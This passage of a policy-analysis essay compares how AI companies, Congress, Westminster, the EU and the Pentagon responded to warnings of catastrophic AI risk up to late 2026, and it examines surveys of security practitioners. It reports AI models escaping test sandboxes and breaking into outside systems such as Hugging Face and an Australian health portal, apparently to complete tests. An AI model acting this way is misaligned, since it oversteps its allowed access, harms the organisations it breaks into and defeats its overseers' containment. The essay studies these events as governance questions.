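California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, while the European Union can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 percent is €300 million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless delay would cost the company 100 million, and that it would lose only the fine if it unlawfully released a dangerous AI model. Under the threshold model, with a fine of 1 million, the company should delay only if the AI model is more than 100/(100 + 1), or 99 percent, likely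 to be dangerous. With a fine of 300 million, the threshold falls to 100/(100 + 300), or 25 percent. Lawsuits and a ruined reputation would lower both thresholds, but California's fine alone would hardly influence the decision.

None of these laws followed a disaster caused by AI, contrary to the prediction that legislatures wait for a shock. But ChatGPT suddenly increased public attention to AI, which may substitute for a shock according to theories of agenda-setting. The laws are also fairly easy for companies to accept because, as Anthropic notes, California, New York and the European Union now require the kind of frameworks that companies had already begun to publish voluntarily.

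### Congress and Westminster

In December 2022 the US Congress ordered the government to assess threats to human survival, including those from emerging technologies. The resulting RAND report, published in October 2024, covered AI. So Congress had put some money into studying the problem, although the order was a small part of a very large defence act.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held closed forums on AI in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* describes one in December on how to prevent "doomsday scenarios". The policy road map that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 said little about such scenarios. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found that the road map and its associated material mentioned existential risks only once, to note that people at one briefing had disagreed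 about them.

Some members of Congress wanted binding rules. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an office to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. Neither proposal had become law by the end of June 2026. Congress came closer to weakening the rules than to adding any. A House budget bill in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

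In August 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for American chip-making and research, partly to compete with China and to avoid depending on factories near it. This fits the prediction that legislatures pass laws to counter a foreign rival before they limit domestic companies.

The two concerns can also help each other. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing that also covered the dangers of American AI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, testified that the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall 2025). He suggested narrow talks with China and perhaps a treaty. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on a bill to require this (Transformer's *Washington is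 waking up to AGI*).

In August 2023, a committee of Britain's House of Commons listed twelve challenges posed by AI, including an "existential" one. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models. On 10 December 2025, members debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating chamber where they could not vote (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025). A few weeks later, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). He cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who had warned of AI systems that might evade human control.

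Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for help with his speech, and so did the peer who opened a longer debate three weeks later (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). Legislators learn of a hazard in roughly this way under the fire-alarm theory, except that here campaigners raised the alarm rather than victims. In May 2026 the former minister Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the country's voluntary approach to testing models. According to Westminster Brief's record, her example was a past harm, the more than three million sexualised images that xAI's model Grok had produced.

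### How often legislators mention catastrophe

The broadest attempt to count concern about AI in Congress is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For the post, one AI model looked up every member's public statements and another scored them. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members. The post lists 21 members, about 4 percent of Congress, who seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously. By its descriptions, about 14 of them were concerned about safety to some degree, and the other seven mainly feared losing a race to China.

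The author admits that the scores are noisy, and members may believe things they have not said in public. Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical backgrounds. Bill Foster had programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a degree in machine learning. They may have understood the danger sooner or spoken about it more.

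A rise in attention can also be temporary. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that speakers at a Senate hearing in May 2025 hardly mentioned catastrophic risks and never mentioned existential ones. At a House subcommittee discussion in April 2026, members feared "destruction", but also worried about pornographic fakes and government staff putting sensitive data into chatbots. One feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force (Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)).

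*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined how politicians in 33 parliaments talk about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53 percent of what they said about threats, which shows that these are the AI threats most familiar to them within that subject. Because the study was about work, it doesn't measure how often the same politicians mentioned catastrophe.

Who legislators hear from about AI may matter as much as how often they discuss it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Companies were therefore well placed to tell senators both about hazards and about which rules would be reasonable.

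### Are the warnings marketing?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about extinction to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. Cigarette makers defended themselves by demanding more research on the harm they were already doing. In his view, AI companies instead advertise enormous future dangers, which makes current ones look small and suggests that only the companies can manage the technology. He points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause actually paused, including Musk, who had founded xAI that month.

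The companies' conduct on particular rules lends this argument some support. In May 2023 Altman told senators that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI laws, including Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law. The Safety Index found a gap between the reassuring public messages and the conduct of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

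The charge is much weaker as an account of where the warnings came from. Legg and Altman gave their warnings years before either had a chatbot to advertise or a law to avoid. Kayser-Bril writes that until recently policymakers understood AI risks to mean proven ones, but Sherman, Delvaux and California's legislature had all raised the larger danger by 2018. Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint about a company in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, writing that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had repeatedly played down the danger when testifying to the House in June 2025.

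A warning can be both sincere and good for business, so what a company gives up is better evidence of its concern than its motives are. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and the company had no product sales to lose by waiting. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons cost it money, though not very much. It also lost Pentagon business in the dispute over Claude's use, but that dispute was not about losing control of AI. According to Amodei, the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but it did so in response to a threat from an adversary.

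The charge therefore explains some of what companies wanted from governments better than it explains why they were worried. Chief executives' calls in 2026 for a slower pace also test the charge, although a company can make such a call without slowing its own work.

### Companies and legislatures on the four steps

The table separates companies by whether their leaders warned early, because an average for the whole industry would hide the difference.

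| Step | Companies that warned early | Other AI companies | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | DeepMind by 2011, OpenAI from its founding in 2015 | Some researchers at Facebook by 2017 | One US member in 2003, a European draft in 2016 |
| Stating | Chief executives, in the 2023 statement | Meta, Amazon and Mistral, in the 2024 commitments | California in 2018, the European Union in 2024 |
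| Resourcing | Safety teams and tests, though OpenAI dissolved one team | Uneven: a framework at Meta, no meaningful safety team found at xAI | A study ordered by the US Congress in 2022; European enforcement staff from 2024 |
| Acting at a cost | Limited safeguards and delays; promises to pause weakened | Little, and Meta weakened its promise too | Binding laws in the European Union, California and New York; none from the US Congress or UK Parliament |

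The legislatures score higher on the last step than on the third, partly because the laws they pass mostly burden others. European and Californian legislators overcame strong industry opposition, but they gave up some of their stricter proposals to do so. xAI is hard to place because Musk personally warned about AI early but his company did little. It is in the second column because the steps measure what an institution accepts, and Musk's fears had not become company policy.

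## How the three responded to the warnings of 2026

From July 2026, AI companies, legislatures and armed forces all had to respond to the same events, so the second half of that year is the closest we have to a direct comparison. However, the companies could examine their own records, while officers and legislators depended mostly on what the companies chose to disclose.

### The disclosures and the staff letter

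In mid-July Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, but did not say where the system came from. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test.

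Meta also disclosed a testing incident in August, and by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 26 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may have been minor.

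In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, OpenAI's staff noticed the danger first but could not get their superiors to act, much as Ocasio's work on attention would predict.

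Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter on 28 July. The number of signatures later rose to 1,171. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, though they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

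The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. But their signatures did not commit their companies, and seven weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown.

In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government evaluate new models before a wider release. In early August *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while members of Congress attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Outsiders cannot judge these measures because they are secret, but the administration may have been more worried than its later public statements suggested.

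### September in public

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 150 million views within days. Leaders in all three institutions then took public positions within three weeks.

| Date | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief | Warned against a "doom loop" of fears about AI |
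| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis | Supported slower development of frontier models |
| By 15 September | President Trump | Called the issue a "hoax" |
| 15 September | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | Called fears of human extinction overstated |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence |
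| 24 September (date of report) | The Pentagon's AI chief | Rejected "unilateral disarmament" |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Signed a voluntary safety accord |

Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. on the 12th. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

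Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists his three proposals. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek cooperation from authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

The technology industry was divided. Zuckerberg argued that each company should make its own models safe, and that "significant liability" already gave it a reason to. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought market forces were enough and wanted no new laws (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Zuckerberg's liability argument is weakest for the largest disasters, because the damages could exceed what a company is able to pay.

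The threshold model helps explain why an executive might support a joint slowdown without slowing down alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose 10 units in a disaster. An unnecessary slowdown would lose it 30 units if it acted alone, because rivals would take its customers, but only 5 if everyone slowed down. The company should slow down alone only if it thinks the chance of a disaster is above 30/(30 + 10), or 75 percent, but it should support a joint slowdown if it thinks the chance is above 5/(5 + 10), or about 33 percent.

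David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their real aim was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. But given the numbers above, a sincere executive who thought a disaster 50 percent likely would refuse the dare, as would an insincere one, so people could infer little about motives from a refusal.

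In Congress, Johnson said that companies were free to slow down, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but agreed that industry should take the lead (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

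Two weeks after his "hoax" remark, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Under it, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, including any that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and make sure models do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check these controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

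The accord bears the president's name and treats AI systems acting outside their instructions as a problem. This is a weak form of stating the threat, one of the four steps. It requires nothing of the government, and the auditors' reports go to the companies' own boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

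On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By November the Pentagon's AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office. Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). Before the order, "super intelligence" usually meant the kind of AI that Sanders and Casar wanted to ban. In federal documents it can now mean any AI program, however simple, so the office's new name is not evidence that the Pentagon is preparing for more powerful AI.

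### What the companies did by December

In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its new model, Astra, because of concerns about cyber attacks. No law required this. The announcement came within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, which fits the prediction that companies take costly action after a shock. The delay can't have been very long, because by October an engineer outside the company had used Astra to decode a letter written to one of Napoleon's generals, according to AFP (2026) in *‘Mixed feelings’*.

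Anthropic's public models were still improving fast in late 2026, whatever the company did to slow itself down. On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, it introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which it said matched or beat human professionals on 41.3 percent of a set of real freelance projects (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, from September, had done so on about 21 percent.

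This does not prove that the two companies broke their word. Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast", and Altman had written that it should be slower than it otherwise could be. But nobody outside a company knows how fast it would otherwise have moved, so a promise to slow down is almost impossible to check. A promise to train no model above a stated size before a stated date would have been much easier to check.

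Both companies also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Huamani reports that this was to include office space, access badges and company laptops. Outsiders with such access could learn of a fault before executives decided whether to publish it. The value of the promise depends on whether evaluators may publish findings the company dislikes and whether staff feel free to talk to them.

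That second condition soon came into question. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

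The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

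Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's findings. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who may share them, and safety staff can break those rules too. But even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong could become more cautious with evaluators. Nokia's middle managers had kept quiet for a similar reason.

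OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay meant giving up a large and prestigious sale, but OpenAI could still raise money privately. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic went ahead and filed to go public on 26 October, according to Fortune (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Basu reports that in a leaked version of its prospectus, Anthropic had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic gave up little by including the warning, but it is still a very unusual thing to tell potential investors.

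The companies that supported a slowdown were somewhere between committing resources to the threat and making sacrifices to address it. They accepted a delay to one model, the presence of outsiders and a postponed share sale, but no company clearly lost its competitive position as a result.

### Bills in Congress and powers in Brussels

The summer's events were close to the kind of shock that theories of legislatures describe. Berkowitz reports that members begged Johnson to keep the House in session before the November elections so that it could act. They already had several bills to choose from, including Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal for government testing.

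| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
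| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules |

Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of these bills by early December. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was preparing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but was not sure it would advance. At their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, three days after the chief executives' appeal, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth, according to several of them.

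This case does not quite disprove the shock theory, since no incident had killed anyone and a bill could still pass. In Kingdon's terms, people had recognised a problem and specialists had proposals ready, but the politics were unfavourable because the president opposed new rules and legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should override state ones.

The Sanders and Casar bill was the most demanding. It would ban any system that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, as well as systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). The ability to deceive is a broad test that models already on sale might meet. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, praised the sponsors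 for confronting the danger but preferred a more measured approach.

Companies were now asking for a law that Republican leaders said was unnecessary, but it was less clear what the companies wanted in it. On 12 September Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. A month later Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. It would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety campaigners found the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

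The European Union had less need for a new law because the European Commission could already enforce the AI Act. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. Even so, because the EU's legislature had acted before the incidents, its officials had a way to demand answers while members of Congress were still choosing between bills.

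### Why the Pentagon's leaders were unmoved

At a defence industry conference in Washington, Michael described Coxon's post as fears about lost jobs, data centres and change collected in "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market and cooperation among companies and with the government could reduce the potential harms (Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026)). In June he had worried about hostile users using models as cyber weapons, not about AI systems acting on their own.

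Two weeks later the Pentagon's AI chief responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." Graham (2026) reports the remark in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, and also reports that more than two million people had used the department's AI platform in a single week, well above its total in May. Slowing down would therefore have disrupted the Pentagon's own work as well as its competition with China.

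Rivalry with China is the most obvious explanation for the Pentagon's position. The word "disarmament" implies that AI is a weapon that an enemy will keep if America gives it up. But fear of China does not lead everyone to the same conclusion. Amodei accepted that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China, but still wanted them to use that lead to slow down. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Rivalry makes a false alarm more damaging, but how much that matters depends on how likely one thinks the danger is.

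Party politics explains less, because the Pentagon rejected a slowdown under both parties. In May 2023, under President Biden, its chief information officer, John Sherman, raised the proposal for a six-month pause and answered with a flat "No" (Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). The main difference is that in 2023 no AI agent had broken out of a test and into another company, so Sherman had better grounds for doubt than Michael did. Party loyalty may explain why Republican leaders in Congress stayed close to Trump, though Hawley, Obernolte and Moran all sponsored bills that he had shown no sign of wanting.

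These statements also should not be treated as the views of the armed forces. Michael, a political appointee and former Uber executive, leads the effort to speed up the military's use of AI. None of the Pentagon statements described here about the slowdown came from a serving officer. No serving American officer seems to have publicly contradicted Michael either, but that is weak evidence of agreement, because officers seldom openly oppose their civilian superiors and one who did so over AI would risk their career.

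Officials' private views may be different, as the survey reported by DiMolfetta suggests. Senior officers can think about remote dangers, at least when the enemy is human. In September General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was telling people to prepare for battles around the moon, according to a headline in Defense One.

In these months, no other country's military leaders appear to have warned publicly about loss of control. British commanders may have left the subject to the AI Security Institute, and Chinese commanders rarely discuss such matters in public.

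The dispute with Anthropic probably affected Michael's tone. He had helped lead the failed negotiations with the company, and on the day he dismissed Coxon's warning he also accused Anthropic of choosing a friendly court for its lawsuit. But the dispute poorly explains the policy. Sherman refused a pause three years before the dispute began, and Coxon accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so an opponent of Anthropic could have welcomed the accusation.

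The dispute shows that the Pentagon could accept considerable disruption over an AI risk. Michael said that by 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and that it would move the rest by the end of the month. It chose to switch, even for Maven, rather than accept a supplier's limits. It did not publicly accept comparable disruption over the possibility that AI might act outside anyone's control.

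## What surveys and experiments show

Officials who disagree with government policy on AI can say so in a confidential survey without risking their careers. Surveys can therefore reveal what security professionals think better than public statements do, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Experiments add evidence of how people behave when an AI system advises them or when they must make decisions in a crisis.

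### What 111 security practitioners said

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and experts more than 70 questions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results in September in *AI and the Future of National Security*. This is the survey DiMolfetta reported.

The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent, but 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

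The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) misreported this probability as a share of people, stating that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". Between a quarter and half of respondents thought loss of control more likely than not, since a quarter of the answers were 75 percent or higher and half were 33 percent or lower. The share could be a third, but the published figures do not establish it. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an even looser version from the launch event, where Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control within a decade, although at least half of them thought it unlikely.

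The press release also describes control as lost "with no way to regain it", while the full report mostly refers to AI operating outside human control. Definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss has to be permanent. If some respondents imagined a runaway program that engineers shut down the next day, and others imagined a permanent loss, that might explain why the answers clustered at both ends of the scale.

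Respondents were much less worried about mass death. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who gives a 33 percent chance of loss of control and a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe on that scale would expect at most 3/33, or about 9 percent, of losses of control to end that way, even if every such catastrophe began with one. Many respondents probably thought people would usually survive a loss of control.

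The institute then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to choose a number.

Only 56 people gave definite answers both to this question and to the one about the likelihood of a catastrophe. Of these, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their own limit and 16 percent put it in the same range, so the survey's headline figure of 61 percent at or above the limit represents about 34 people. If the other 55 respondents had also given definite answers to both questions, the share could have been anywhere from 31 percent (34 of 111), if all of them thought the risk was below their limit, to 80 percent (89 of 111), if none did. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan,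 the retired general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, nevertheless attribute the view to "a majority of respondents".

### Who answered, and who paid

The institute recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the 111 who finished, 87 percent had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and over 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The sample was therefore very unlikely to include officials who had never thought about AI.

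Serving officers were only some of the survey's respondents, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report the officers' answers separately. Among respondents with government experience, 47 percent, or about 45 people, had worked at the Defense Department at some point. That group includes civilian and former officials. Others came from the State Department, the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

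A poll at Harvard University suggests how much an interested audience can differ from a broader group. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event on the subject answered a slightly reworded version before it began, and their median was between 40 and 60 percent. The wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

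The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, paid for the security survey and was a partner in it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting predictions, helped design the questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they alone are responsible for the analysis. They are open about its weaknesses, but the funder's interests are a good reason to rely on their tables rather than their press release.

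Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured the ones near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound responsible. When the institute asked for early, middle and late estimates of when AI would reach and then surpass human level, 17 respondents, about one in seven, gave dates in an impossible order. The researchers kept only the middle estimates from these people. Because they struggled with a question about probabilities, the answers about catastrophe may contain similar mistakes that no automatic check would catch.

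The survey closed six days before OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the results are a useful baseline from before the summer's disclosures. A repeat survey might well find more concern. Even in this survey, none of the 42 people who answered the optional questions on cyber security was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits, and 48 percent thought that regaining control depended entirely on how the system was built.

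### Researchers, company staff, legislators and cadets

AI specialists outside government also give high estimates, but for a much broader set of harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 risks, assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at cyber attack, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. With practical safeguards, the estimates still exceeded 10 percent for five risks. The experts also named national security as one of the three most vulnerable sectors.

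Their definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a comparable harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy. A large enough cyber attack could therefore count without killing anyone. The 18 risks overlap heavily, so the experts' estimates should not be added up. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent, but because of the overlap the estimates do not imply a chance that high. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study.

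Evidence on company staff is much thinner. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 AI specialists and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 4.71 among safety researchers, 3.95 among academics and 3.71 among people in industry. The industry group also agreed most strongly that people overstate catastrophic risks. It had fewer than 20 members, and they did not necessarily work for frontier AI companies. Still, the result suggests that the 1,171 employees who signed July's open letter may not speak for their colleagues, and nobody knows how many others read it and declined to sign.

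Surveys of American legislators have mostly covered state and local officials. *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study how AI becomes a partisan issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers 524 local elected officials questioned in spring 2022 and 504 questioned a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. For Congress, the best available substitute for a survey is *What Washington Says About AGI*, which scores members' public statements.

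By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed a statement on the risk from superintelligence after one-to-one briefings from the campaign group ControlAI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Signing is a small step for a legislator, but eleven members of the House of Commons, from three parties, went further and sponsored an amendment that would make ministers report on the possible causes of an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

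Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets were more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers, but less inclined to call it sinister or to think it more accurate than people.

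| Group and source | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April to July 2026 | 111 | Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| The same | The same | 111 | Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| The same | The same | 111 | Chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
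| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 1,321 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2025 | 272 | Chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| AI specialists (Field) | Published 2025 | 111, fewer than 20 in industry | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed; industry less strongly than academics |
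| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | May 2025 | 236 | Worry about AI's dangers (percentage agreeing minus percentage disagreeing) | 36, against 16 among the public |
| US Congress (*What Washington Says About AGI*) | January 2026 | Members' public statements | Does the member take AGI seriously? | 21 members, about 4% |
| UK parliamentarians (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*) | By May 2026 | People briefed by campaigners | Will you sign a statement on superintelligence? | 125 signed |

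The safest comparisons are within a single row, between cadets and the public or between industry and academics, because both groups answered the same question. Hardly any two rows are comparable. The closest pair is the two on extinction, where the security practitioners look less worried than the AI researchers, the reverse of what the 33 percent figure suggests. Even this comparison is loose, because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, both of which would raise their estimates.

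A minority of the AI researchers gave very high answers, which made the group's mean more than three times its median. The Delphi study's figures are means, so a few alarmed experts could have raised them in the same way.

### Fear of AI can go with support for military AI

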